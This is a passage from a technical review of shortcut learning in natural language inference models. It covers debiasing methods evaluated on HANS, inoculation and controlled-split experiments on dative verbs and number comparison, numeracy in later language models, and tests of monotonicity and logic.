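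A drawback of this method is that BERT learns little from entailed pairs that the bias model already handles, yet has to label such pairs without that model's help at test time. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) gives a similar explanation for the small drop in accuracy on ordinary test data, and tries to offset it by adding the ordinary training loss to the product's loss.

The independence assumption can also fail. Clark and colleagues put an artificial cue at the start of MNLI hypotheses and a mark at the end that showed whether the cue was reliable or random. The bias model saw only the cue. When the mark indicated a random cue, the main model gave the cue's label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. It had learned to cancel the bias model's mistakes and kept doing so after the bias model was removed. Overlap could cause the same problem, since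 about half of the MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation only in the premise, which signals that overlap is unreliable for those pairs.

Their remedy multiplies the bias model's log-probabilities by a weight that the main model learns for each pair. This raised the 22.5% to 34.5%. But the main model can set the weight to zero and learn the bias itself, so they added a penalty to discourage this. They chose the penalty's strength by the score on the test set.

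### How much the designers had to know

The bias model for HANS uses features of the words that the premise and hypothesis share. Its designers chose these features because they knew what HANS tests. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) compared several bias models using a similar method. Training against a hand-built overlap model, which got every non-entailed HANS pair wrong, produced the best main model. Training against a hypothesis-only model helped less because that model cannot detect overlap.

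A model trained without HANS pairs can still be tuned on HANS. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained the main model and a bias-only model together, and raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 4.4 points with product of experts and by 7.4 with another loss function. HANS has no separate development set, so the researchers chose settings by the score on HANS itself, which probably makes these gains somewhat too high.

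*Learning from others' mistakes* uses a weak model trained on the same data instead of specifying the bias in advance. The weak model learns the easy patterns, whatever they are, and its errors show which pairs do not fit them. In a later comparison in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025), this worked at least as well as specifying the bias. BERT-base scored 62.4% on HANS with ordinary training, 69.7% with product of experts and 71.8% with the weak model. Both debiasing methods lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 83.8%.

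### Which pairs BERT learns first

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, also avoid a bias model. They give each training pair a shortcut score between 0 and 1, which combines two measures:

- Telltale words: the measure is 1 if either of the two words that contribute most to BERT's prediction is among the 5% most strongly tied to a label, and 0 otherwise. To rank words, Du and colleagues multiply PMI by how often the word and label occur together, which favours common words such as "not".
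- Early learning: the measure is high if the same words drive the prediction after the first pass through the data as at the end of training. It is 0 if the predicted label has changed.

They then split MNLI's training pairs into two halves by score and trained BERT on the high-scoring half first. Accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs rose quickly during that half, then fell when training moved to the low-scoring half. Du and colleagues conclude that in ordinary training, with the pairs in random order, BERT learns the shortcut pairs first and the harder ones later.

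The experiment is partly circular, because early learning is one of the two measures that define a shortcut pair. A pair that is easy for legitimate reasons would also score high for early learning. The results for telltale words are more independent. For 51% of the training pairs, at least one of the two most important words was in the top 5%. The most important word was in the hypothesis for 76% of entailments, 95% of contradictions and 96% of neutral pairs.

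Their remedy makes BERT less certain about shortcut pairs. An ordinary BERT, the teacher, first gives each pair its label probabilities *tⱼ*. If the pair's shortcut score is *b*, the softened probabilities are

*sⱼ* = *tⱼ*^(1−*b*) / Σₖ *tₖ*^(1−*b*).

If the score *b* is 0, the teacher's probabilities don't change, and if it is 1, every label gets one third. A score of 0.5 turns teacher probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% into 68%, 16% and 16%. A second BERT then trains on targets that give the softened probabilities a weight of 80% and the correct label a weight of 20%, so for a pair with *b* = 1, the target for the correct label is only 47%.

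Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.0% on HANS and from 75.4% to 77.1% on MNLI's hard split, which contains the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Ordinary MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. Product of experts did slightly better on HANS in their tests, at 58.6%, but lost two points on MNLI.

As a control, Du and colleagues assigned the shortcut scores to training pairs at random. HANS accuracy still rose to 55.3%, a gain more than half as large as the one from the original scores, so much of the improvement on HANS may come from softer targets in general. On the hard split, however, random scores lowered accuracy to 73.7%. The original scores therefore do seem to identify pairs with telltale words, as intended, but they are less informative about overlap.

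### Exceptions that the data must already contain

All these methods give more influence to exceptions in the training data, so their success depends on how many there are. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) varied this number by adding an artificial cue to MNLI.

| Training pairs on which the cue is right | Ordinary test | Test pairs on which the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
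| 60% | 84.1% | 78.5% |
| 70% | 83.9% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 70.4% |
| 90% | 83.6% | 61.7% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the exceptions fell by 17 points. Tu and colleagues' removal experiment showed that encoders also need MNLI to contain exceptions to the overlap rule to do well on HANS. A product of experts cannot replace these exceptions, because if overlap always went with entailment, the bias model would be right on every high-overlap pair and the main model would learn almost nothing from those pairs.

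Pretraining helps BERT generalise from the exceptions that matter for HANS, but not from every kind. Tu and colleagues also trained BERT to identify paraphrases, with and without pretraining, on data containing 247 exceptions. On the PAWS question pairs, the pretrained model scored 36.1% and the model without pretraining scored 40.6%. Tu and colleagues infer that harder patterns, such as those in the long PAWS questions, need more exceptions, and that pretraining does not let a model generalise to patterns missing from its training data.

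One suggestion is to train on several datasets at once, with a shared encoder and a separate output layer for each dataset. With suitable additional datasets, this improved accuracy on the challenge sets without lowering it on the ordinary ones, mainly because the model generalised better from the training examples that contradict the shortcut. The method requires finding datasets that help, but not knowing the shortcut in advance.

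### Letting a language model look for the cues

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates the search for biases. Ravuru and Srivastava use four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and writes each suspected cue as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any pair.
2. A program runs the code on 5,000 pairs and keeps the cues that are reliably associated with a label, including on pairs held back for this check. Of 625 candidates, ten remained. They include high overlap, negation in the hypothesis and a hypothesis much longer than the premise.
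3. In the rewriting test already described, a cue passes if its removal clearly lowers the trained model's probability for the associated label. Nine cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa.
4. A small bias model that sees only these true-or-false values joins the main model in a product of experts.

The table gives averages over three runs of BERT-base. The row for entailed pairs is derived from the other HANS scores.

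| Test | Ordinary training | With *UNMASK* cues |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| All of HANS | 52.4% | 63.8% |
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| Non-entailed, subsequence | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Non-entailed, constituent | 5.3% | 29.0% |
| Entailed | 99.4% | 94.8% |

The gain on lexical overlap is too large to be chance, but its size is very uncertain, because the three runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried simpler ways of finding cues, such as ranking single words by PMI, and these reached about 40%. They ran these alternatives with only one seed, and *UNMASK* scored about 51% with that seed. This 11-point lead is weak evidence that *UNMASK* is better, because its own runs differ by 37 points.

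The starting score is also unusually low. Tu and colleagues' BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS with ordinary training, almost as much as BERT with the *UNMASK* cues. One likely reason is that Ravuru and Srivastava trained for less time. They made five passes in batches of 1,024 pairs, or about 1,900 weight updates, while Tu and colleagues allowed 20 passes in batches of 32, or up to 245,000 updates. Some of the gain might therefore disappear if the ordinary model were trained for longer. RoBERTa-base, which started at 74.5%, gained only 3.5 points.

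GPT-4o's discovery of the overlap cue was also not fully independent. Its instructions include looking for patterns that compare the two sentences, and list "set intersection for word overlap" as an example of what the code may check. GPT-4o was probably also trained on papers about MNLI's biases. A better test would use a dataset with shortcuts that nobody has described.

### Two methods from 2025

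Korakakis and colleagues' own method, InterpoLL, works on the vectors inside the model. A very small BERT first learns MNLI, and its errors mark the likely exceptions. Whenever the main model trains on a pair that the small BERT labelled correctly, the program mixes in an exception with the same label:

*z* = (1 − λ)*v* + λ*v′*.

Here *v* is the pair's final vector at the front marker, *v′* is the exception's, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, an entailed pair with high overlap might be mixed with an entailed pair with low overlap. The mixture keeps what the two entailments have in common, but overlap predicts its label less well. Over five runs, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6% on HANS and hardly changed on MNLI, going from 84.9% to 84.6%. RoBERTa-large improved from 74.7% to 80.1% on HANS, but Tu and colleagues had reached 77.1% with ordinary training.

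In *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a first model trains with a penalty on confident wrong answers. A second model learns from the first with a random part of its own attention hidden. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each word influences the others, and hiding part of it is meant to stop the second model from always relying on the same few words. BERT-base improved from 61.5% to 70.7% on HANS and lost one point on matched MNLI. Neither method requires researchers to specify the overlap bias.

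### Whether a higher HANS score means fewer shortcuts

A model could do better on non-entailed pairs just by answering "entailment" less often, so the table compares three methods with BERT-base on both entailed and non-entailed pairs. For PAWS, paraphrases take the place of entailed pairs. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) replaces a hand-built bias model with auxiliary models called bias experts.

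| Method and test | Entailed pairs or paraphrases | Other pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias experts, HANS | 99.4% → 93.5% | 26.7% → 51.8% | 63.1% → 72.6% |
| *UNMASK* cues, HANS | 99.4% → 94.8% | 5.4% → 32.9% | 52.4% → 63.8% |
| Hidden attention, PAWS | 85.2% → 69.8% | 23.2% → 54.6% | 54.2% → 62.2% |

All three methods lose accuracy on pairs where overlap gives the right answer. The loss is largest on PAWS, at 15 points. But average accuracy rises, so the models have become better at distinguishing these pairs from those where overlap gives the wrong answer.

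Models trained with these methods may still encode overlap. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier can detect the cue from a model's internal vectors, on a scale where higher means easier. The score was 2.9 for ordinary BERT, 3.9 for BERT after product of experts, and 2.7 for BERT after InterpoLL. Product of experts improved HANS accuracy but made overlap easier to detect. These results are compatible, since a model may need to represent overlap to correct for it.

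Ravuru and Srivastava found the opposite mismatch. They also retrained only BERT's output layer, on data in which each cue was equally common with every label. Removing the cues from MNLI pairs then changed BERT's probabilities 62% less than before, compared with 52% less after product of experts. But this retraining did not improve HANS accuracy. Part of the 62% reduction could reflect lower confidence, which makes every change in probability smaller.

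Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for models that find answers in a text, in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* For five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, they measured how much each model's accuracy dropped on questions that the shortcut cannot solve. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with rankings by accuracy on datasets from other sources. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.75 for NewsQA but only 0.09 for Natural Questions. It was 0.70 for the ordinary test set. Agreement can be low partly because the other datasets contain some of the same shortcuts, so a model can do well on them without having learned the task.

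HANS is less open to this objection, because McCoy and colleagues built it to test for one shortcut. But a test of overlap is weak evidence about other weaknesses. Korakakis and colleagues also ran Naik and colleagues' stress tests on nine earlier methods for reducing shortcuts. All nine raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but the change in average stress-test accuracy ranged from −1.0 to +0.2 points. Only InterpoLL clearly improved both, gaining 3.6 points on the stress tests.

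## Whether an inoculated BERT learns rules for numbers and dative verbs

A model that passes a challenge set after inoculation may have learned the phenomenon being tested, such as how to compare quantities, or only the dataset's particular sentence patterns, words and numbers. Ordinary inoculation cannot distinguish between these, because the fine-tuning examples resemble the test examples in every respect. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) proposed changing one property at a time between the fine-tuning and test sets while keeping everything else the same. If accuracy falls, the changed property is probably the reason.

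They tried this with BERT-base, already fine-tuned on MNLI, and took two phenomena from the diagnostic set of *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tests:

- Dative alternation: verbs such as "lend" and "bake" allow two word orders, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him."
- Number comparison: "I have had more than 2 drinks tonight" entails that I have had more than 1.

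### Templates from real sentences

Rozen and colleagues built their pairs in four steps.

1. They searched the MNLI training premises for sentences with the phenomenon and picked suitable ones by hand. One was about Saudi allies who aren't willing to lend "us" their air bases.
2. They replaced at least four phrases with slots and kept the key words, here the verb "lend".
3. Crowdworkers filled one slot at a time while the rest of the sentence stayed as it was. A new phrase could be at most one word longer or shorter than the old one. Combining six phrases per slot gave hundreds of premises per template.
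4. A program wrote hypotheses that differ from the premise only in the phenomenon, so it knew their labels.

This produced 91,000 dative pairs from 28 templates and 602,000 number pairs from 30 templates.

| | Datives | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | "The allies … have promised to lend Italy some of their land." | "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years." |
| Entailment | "… lend some of their land to Italy." | "… lasted more than 2 years." |
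| Neutral | none | "… lasted 8 years." |
| Contradiction | "… lend Italy." | "… lasted less than 5 years." |

The dative hypothesis is a contradiction because removing the land from the sentence makes Italy the thing lent. A second type of entailed hypothesis removes the recipient instead, as in "… lend some of their land."

Some number labels depend on a convention for reading numbers. If a union has more than 4 thousand members, the dataset labels "3 thousand members" a contradiction, which takes "3" to mean exactly 3. *TabVer* (2024), a paper on checking claims against tables, describes a second reading, in which a number means "at least" that many. The hypothesis would then follow from the premise. A few of BERT's errors before inoculation could therefore come from a different reading of the number.

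### Two patterns of failure

Before inoculation, BERT did badly on both phenomena, but in different ways.

| Test | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Datives | 99.9% | – | 2.3% | 50.8% |
| Numbers | 50.3% | 1.7% | 55.3% | 39.8% |

BERT labeled nearly all the dative pairs as entailments. Rozen and colleagues attribute this to the high word overlap in every pair. The result closely matches BERT's behavior on HANS. The contradictory hypothesis about Italy is a continuous sequence of words from its premise, and BERT scored only 4% on HANS's non-entailed pairs of that kind.

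The number pairs overlap just as much, yet BERT split them between entailment and contradiction and almost never labeled them neutral. This may be because workers usually wrote MNLI's neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause, so a near-copy of the premise with one phrase changed is probably rarely neutral in MNLI.

The overall score of 39.8% overstates BERT's performance. Rozen and colleagues describe the labels in this test as balanced, but the accuracies for the three labels in the table average only 35.8%. The average is 39.8% if they are weighted by how often the program generates each label, which is 4 entailments, 6 neutral pairs and 12 contradictions in every 22. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 55% on that mix.

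### The verdict from ordinary inoculation

Rozen and colleagues then inoculated BERT with samples of increasing size, with no template appearing in both the fine-tuning and test sets. With about 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on contradictions rose from almost zero to 90%, while MNLI accuracy fell by about 2 points. For numbers, BERT needed about 10,000 examples to do well and became nearly perfect with 100,000, while MNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points.

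Under the criteria of the inoculation method, the results for both numbers and dative verbs suggest a dataset weakness. The drop in performance on MNLI also slightly fits Outcome 3, especially for numbers.

The inoculation sets were large, however. Ten thousand examples equal 2.5% of the MNLI training set, and 100,000 equal a quarter of it, whereas Liu and colleagues stopped at 1,000. An experimenter who stopped there might have concluded that BERT could not learn number comparison. Rozen and colleagues used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷, nearly thirty times lower than the lowest that Devlin and colleagues recommend for BERT. Each example therefore changed the weights very little, so the number of examples needed depends partly on the learning rate.

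### New verbs, longer sentences and unseen numbers

The controlled splits change the picture for numbers and qualify it for datives.

| Phenomenon | Change between fine-tuning and test | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Datives | a different main verb | little |
| Datives | simple sentences, then complex ones | lower than after fine-tuning on complex sentences |
| Numbers | a different level of sentence complexity | at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples |
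| Numbers | 30–49, then 60–79 or 200–299 | below 70% even after 20,000 examples |

For the verb test, Rozen and colleagues used the same templates in both sets but put in new phrases and a new verb. BERT did about as well as it had with the old verb, so what it had learned was not tied to "lend" or any other single word.

BERT had more trouble with sentence structure. A premise counted as simple if it had fewer than 16 words and a verb near the top of the parse tree, the diagram of how the phrases nest. A complex premise had more than 25 words and a deeply nested verb. BERT handled simple test sentences well whatever it had trained on, but it handled complex ones well only if it had trained on complex sentences.

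A model could produce this result with a crude rule that checks whether the end of the premise is missing from the hypothesis. In the Italy example, the land comes last in the premise, and both entailed hypotheses mention it while the contradiction does not, so the rule gets all three right. It fails in long sentences when other phrases follow the object. Rozen and colleagues did not test for this rule, but they also conclude that BERT had not separated the dative pattern from the positions of the phrases around it.

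Sentence structure hardly mattered for numbers. The hypothesis repeats the premise except for a short phrase, so BERT can compare "more than 7" with "more than 2" and ignore the rest. The range of the numbers had a large effect. After fine-tuning on numbers from 30 to 49, BERT did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but its accuracy on other ranges levelled off below 70%. The accuracy curve for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 was almost the same as the curve for numbers from 200 to 299.

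This reverses the earlier diagnosis for numbers. Ordinary inoculation drew its fine-tuning and test numbers from the same range, so it could only show that BERT had learned to compare numbers in that range. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the failure on other ranges reveals an inherent weakness of the model. For datives, the diagnosis of a dataset weakness stands, but the examples added to fix it must include complex sentences.

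### What BERT had learned about numbers

Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT mostly memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare. This is easily possible for the narrow range, because the 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form 400 ordered pairs, and each pair appears about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

But memorised pairs are a poor explanation for BERT's earlier success with 100,000 examples. Those examples used numbers from 2 to 999, which form about a million ordered pairs. If the program drew the numbers evenly, BERT saw at most a tenth of the pairs and was still nearly perfect on the test. It more likely learned roughly where each number it had seen belongs in the order, which would help with new pairs of those numbers but not with numbers it hadn't seen.

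BERT's scores on unseen ranges, which reach a ceiling just below 70%, are roughly what a model would get if it understood "more than" and "less than" but couldn't tell which of two unfamiliar numbers is larger. Of the 22 kinds of pair, 16 have a label that depends on which number is larger (all 4 entailments, all 6 neutral pairs and 6 of the contradictions). The model would have to guess between two labels on these and would get about 8 right. It could recognise the other 6 contradictions without knowing the order, for instance when "more than 7" becomes "less than 7", so it would get 14 of 22 right, or 64%. If the three labels are equally common, the score would be between about 58% and 72%, depending on how the model guesses. BERT may well have carried its understanding of the phrases over to the new ranges and failed only to order the numbers.

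In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for numerical order in BERT's internal vectors. They left BERT unchanged and trained a small network, called a probe, to pick the largest of five similar numbers from their vectors. Guessing would score 20%. ELMo, an earlier pretrained model, builds its vectors from single characters, whereas BERT uses word fragments.

| Probe's training range | Test range | BERT | ELMo |
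|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | same | 95% | 98% |
| 0–999 | same | 62% | 88% |
| 0–9,999 | same | 52% | 76% |
| 0–150 | 151–160 | 35% | 65% |
| 0–150 | 151–180 | 11% | 57% |
| 0–150 | 151–200 | 14% | 38% |

BERT's vectors contain information about the size of numbers, since the probe beats guessing on new numbers within its range. The probe soon falls below chance on numbers just outside that range. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this happens because BERT splits numbers into word fragments, and two numbers of similar size can split into quite different pieces. ELMo's better scores are consistent with this explanation, although the two models differ in other ways.

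Whether this is an "inherent weakness" depends on how much training data one allows. Pal and Baral (2021), in *Investigating Numeracy Learning Ability of a Text-to-Text Transfer Model*, fine-tuned T5 to find the smallest of three numbers. When the largest version trained on numbers below 100, it scored 100% within that range and 22% on numbers from 100 to 100,000. When it trained on numbers below 10,000, it scored 97% within that range and 81% on numbers from 10,000 to 100,000. Part of the improvement comes from an easier test, because the unseen numbers now had at most about one more digit than the training numbers. Pal and Baral doubt that more data can eliminate the difference, since there is always a larger number. But training on the common ranges might be enough for an NLI model that reads ordinary text.

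### The same question for 36 phenomena

Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, extended the approach to 36 phenomena, from negation to puns. They used a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset. They could not vary sentence length or number range across such different material, so they split each dataset by difficulty. An item's score is

log₂ *p*(correct label, given the sentences) − log₂ *p*(correct label, given nothing),

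where each probability comes from a model fine-tuned with that kind of input. If the probability rises from 1/3 to 0.9, the score is 1.4 bits and the item is easy. If it drops to 0.1, the score is −1.7 and the item is hard.

Inoculation brought RoBERTa to high accuracy on about 64% of the phenomena. But what it learned carried over between the easy and hard halves for only 22%, including comparatives and conditionals, and failed to carry over for 58%. On a dataset about relations between entities, inoculation brought accuracy to 90.9%. A model trained on the easy half scored 83% on easy items and 38% on hard ones, while one trained on the hard half scored 98% on hard items and 53% on easy ones.

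Results from this split are harder to interpret than those from the split by number range. Easy and hard items can differ in many ways, so a drop does not show what the model failed to generalise over. By design, the hard half also contains the items that a fine-tuned model got wrong or was unsure about, so rules learned from the easy half are likely to fail there. Still, good inoculation scores did not predict which skills would carry over.

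### Number inference in later models

NLI models of BERT's time were weak on quantities in general. In *EQUATE*, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) tested nine of them, and on average they did no better than always giving the most common label.

No published study appears to have repeated the 30–49 split with a later model, but indirect evidence suggests that the failure does not persist in its original form. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that LLMs compare two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. A model that can already order numbers does not need to learn the order from a challenge set.

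The closest recent NLI test, *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2025), is in Japanese. It tested GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1 on templates filled with names, adjectives and numbers. The models often judged that "Taro is heavier than Hanako" entails "Taro is heavy", possibly because the sentences share words. Adding one solved example from the same template to the prompt raised accuracy for all three models tested this way. When the example was closely related but had a different label, GPT-4o still improved slightly, but the two Llama models got worse, especially the one with extra Japanese training. That model seems to have relied heavily on the example's label, which is the prompting equivalent of learning the dataset. The study kept the numbers within a natural range for each sentence,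 such as fewer than five apples, so its results do not show how the models handle unusual numbers.

Outside NLI, models still lose accuracy when numbers are written in a less convenient form. Yuchi and colleagues asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, but seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored only 50% to 70%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe could read the right answer from the open models' internal vectors in at least 93% of cases, so these models encoded the information but did not use it. Fine-tuning raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. But the fine-tuning and test questions came from the same program and had the same wording, so it is unclear whether the models learned a general rule, which is the question Rozen and colleagues asked about BERT.

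Units cause a similar problem. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close. When the smallest Qwen3 model compared metric lengths that were close, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in its preferences, while the true difference in length explained 2%. These cues are shortcuts in the same sense as word overlap.

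Larger numbers can also impair a model's reasoning. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the scale of the numbers in school word problems and counted logical errors separately from calculation errors. Logical errors became more common as the numbers moved further from the originals, even though the steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same. Most of the models tested were small.

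Much stronger models show the same weakness when they answer without reasoning first. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested three model families on basic tasks such as comparison, conversion and arithmetic, using both numbers of the benchmark's usual length and longer ones.

| Model | Usual length | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
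| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

These drops differ somewhat from BERT's. Ni did not fine-tune the models on the shorter numbers, and longer numbers take more steps to add or multiply, so some loss would occur even in a model that had learned the rules. Extended reasoning cut Gemini 3's drop from 29 points to 1.4, but used about 21 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). This suggests that Gemini 3 has learned procedures that work for longer numbers but often cannot carry them out in a direct answer. BERT has no comparable way to write out intermediate steps before it chooses a label.

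## Logic, monotonicity and negation tests

"More than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years", but negation reverses the inference, so "not more than 2 years" entails "not more than 7 years". The same reversal happens with ordinary nouns and verbs, and a model that labels pairs by word overlap or typical word changes will miss it.

### How a word change affects entailment

If all dogs ran, then all small dogs ran, because small dogs are dogs. But if some dogs ran, it does not follow that some small dogs ran, because the dogs that ran may all have been large. With "some", the inference goes from specific to general, so "some small dogs ran" entails "some dogs ran".

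To state the reason in terms of sets, let *D* be the set of dogs, *S* the set of small dogs and *R* the set of things that ran. Then *S* ⊆ *D*.

- "All dogs ran" means *D* ⊆ *R*. Then *S* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *R*, so all small dogs ran.
- "Some dogs ran" means that *D* and *R* share a member. That member need not be in *S*. But any member that *S* and *R* share is also in *D*.

A position in a sentence is upward monotone if replacing the expression there with a more general one keeps the sentence true, and downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one does. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) gives the same definition. The sentence "all dogs ran" contains both kinds of position. "Dogs" is in a downward monotone position, and "ran" is in an upward monotone one because the sentence entails "all dogs moved". After "exactly five", replacing a noun with a more general or more specific one can make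 a true sentence false.

Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "She danced" entails "she moved", but "she did not move" entails "she did not dance". A second negation restores the direction. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) also lists "few", "without" and "at most" among the expressions that create downward contexts.

SNLI's crowd workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by replacing a specific word with a more general one. A model can learn from these examples that a more general word means entailment, which is usually right in sentences without negation and wrong in downward-entailing contexts. Word overlap does not help either, because the two sentences differ by only a word or two whether or not the first entails the second.

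### Eight semantic fragments

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested monotonicity inferences alongside basic logic in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*. A semantic fragment is a small part of English whose sentences translate into formal logic, so a program can generate sentence pairs and work out their labels. Six of the eight fragments cover logic, and the other two cover monotonicity, one in a simple version and one in a hard version.

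| Fragment | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Dave has only visited Israel. | Dave didn't visit Russia. | entailment |
| Boolean ("and") | Travis, Arthur, Henry and Dan have only visited Georgia. | Dan didn't visit Rwanda. | entailment |
| Quantifiers | Someone visited every person. | A person visited Mark. | entailment |
| Counting | Nellie has visited Carrie, Billie, John … and Arthur. | Nellie has visited more than 10 people. | entailment |
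| Conditionals | If Francisco has visited Potsdam then Tyrone has visited Pampa, and Francisco has visited Potsdam. | Tyrone has visited Pampa. | entailment |
| Comparatives | Mitchell is as tall as John, and John is taller than Gordon and Erik. | Erik is taller than Gordon. | neutral |
| Monotonicity (two fragments) | All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced. | A brown or black poodle saw exactly 5 stallions who danced. | entailment |

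Each logic fragment has 3,000 training pairs, 1,000 development pairs and 1,000 test pairs. The people and places in the test pairs never occur in the training pairs, so a model can't pass by memorising facts about particular names.

For monotonicity, the program marks every word in a premise as upward, downward or neither. It then uses a list of relations, such as poodles being dogs and dogs being mammals, to replace words. Changing a word in the permitted direction gives an entailment, and changing it in the opposite direction gives a neutral pair. To make a contradiction, the program negates the verb or replaces "some", "many" or "every" with "no". The simple version uses five quantifiers and at most one relative clause per sentence, while the hard version uses 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses. The list also includes the rule that "all" entails "some", which assumes that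 the animals exist.

### Lossless inoculation

Richardson and colleagues introduced lossless inoculation, the variant that also takes accuracy on the original task into account. For each number of fine-tuning examples, from 50 to 3,000, they trained many versions of a model with different learning rates and numbers of passes, and for BERT also with different random seeds. They then kept the version with the highest value of

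½ × (accuracy on the fragment + accuracy on the original benchmark).

Lossless inoculation selects the setting with the highest average accuracy on the fragment and MNLI, whereas Liu and colleagues selected by challenge accuracy alone. Suppose one setting gives 99% on the fragment and 60% on MNLI, and another gives 95% and 84%. Selecting by challenge accuracy would favor the first, but lossless inoculation would favor the second because its average is 89.5% rather than 79.5%. The method aims to preserve MNLI accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, since a model that gains 50 points on the fragment and loses 20 on MNLI still has a better average than before.

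The table gives average accuracy before and after inoculation with each fragment. The "before" scores for ESIM and the decomposable attention model come from versions trained on SNLI, and the "after" scores from versions trained on MNLI.

| Model | Six logic fragments | Two monotonicity fragments | Average change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3% → 98.0% | 62.8% → 97.8% | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 44.3% → 86.4% | 62.8% → 96.5% | −5.9 |
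| Decomposable attention | 42.1% → 71.7% | 48.4% → 93.5% | −6.7 |

For BERT, this is close to Outcome 1, a dataset weakness, after additional training on at most 3,000 examples, or 0.3% of SNLI and MNLI combined. This training often took only minutes.

All the models learned the monotonicity fragment without losing accuracy on their original benchmarks. Learning the comparatives fragment substantially reduced the older models' accuracy on those benchmarks. The decomposable attention model never mastered comparatives, probably because it ignores word order, which had also limited its performance on HANS.

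### What the templates give away

A program wrote the training and test pairs with the same rules, so BERT's 98% score does not show that it learned logic. For example, Richardson and colleagues published simplified rules for the conditionals, in which every premise contains a sentence such as "if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia" and one of the facts below.

| Fact in the premise | Hypothesis | Label |
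|---|---|---|
| Dave visited Israel. | Bill visited Russia. | entailment |
| Dave visited Israel. | Bill didn't visit Russia. | contradiction |
| Dave didn't visit Israel. | either of the two | neutral |

A model can label all of these by looking for "didn't". The label is neutral if the word occurs in the premise, contradiction if it occurs only in the hypothesis, and entailment if it occurs in neither. This rule doesn't depend on the word "if" or on the names, so it still works when the test set uses new names. The full fragment may contain patterns that break the rule, but none of the published ones do.

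Richardson and colleagues tested whether one sentence of each pair is enough to predict the label by training simple classifiers on that sentence alone. On the monotonicity fragments, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 56.7% and the premise-only classifier scored 57.4%. Always guessing the most common label scores 34.0%, so either sentence alone reveals a good deal about the label. Richardson and colleagues nevertheless consider the classifiers' scores low and take them as evidence that the fragments are not trivial.

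They also replaced all the nouns and verbs in a monotonicity development set with words that do not occur in training. BERT still did well, so it had learned more than a list of word pairs, though the sentence patterns stayed the same. Models that they trained on a fragment alone, without SNLI or MNLI, usually mastered the fragment but scored below chance on the GLUE diagnostic set, whose hand-written sentences test many of the same kinds of logic. This test is harsher than inoculation because the models had no other NLI training, but it shows that a model can master a fragment without learning a skill it can use elsewhere.

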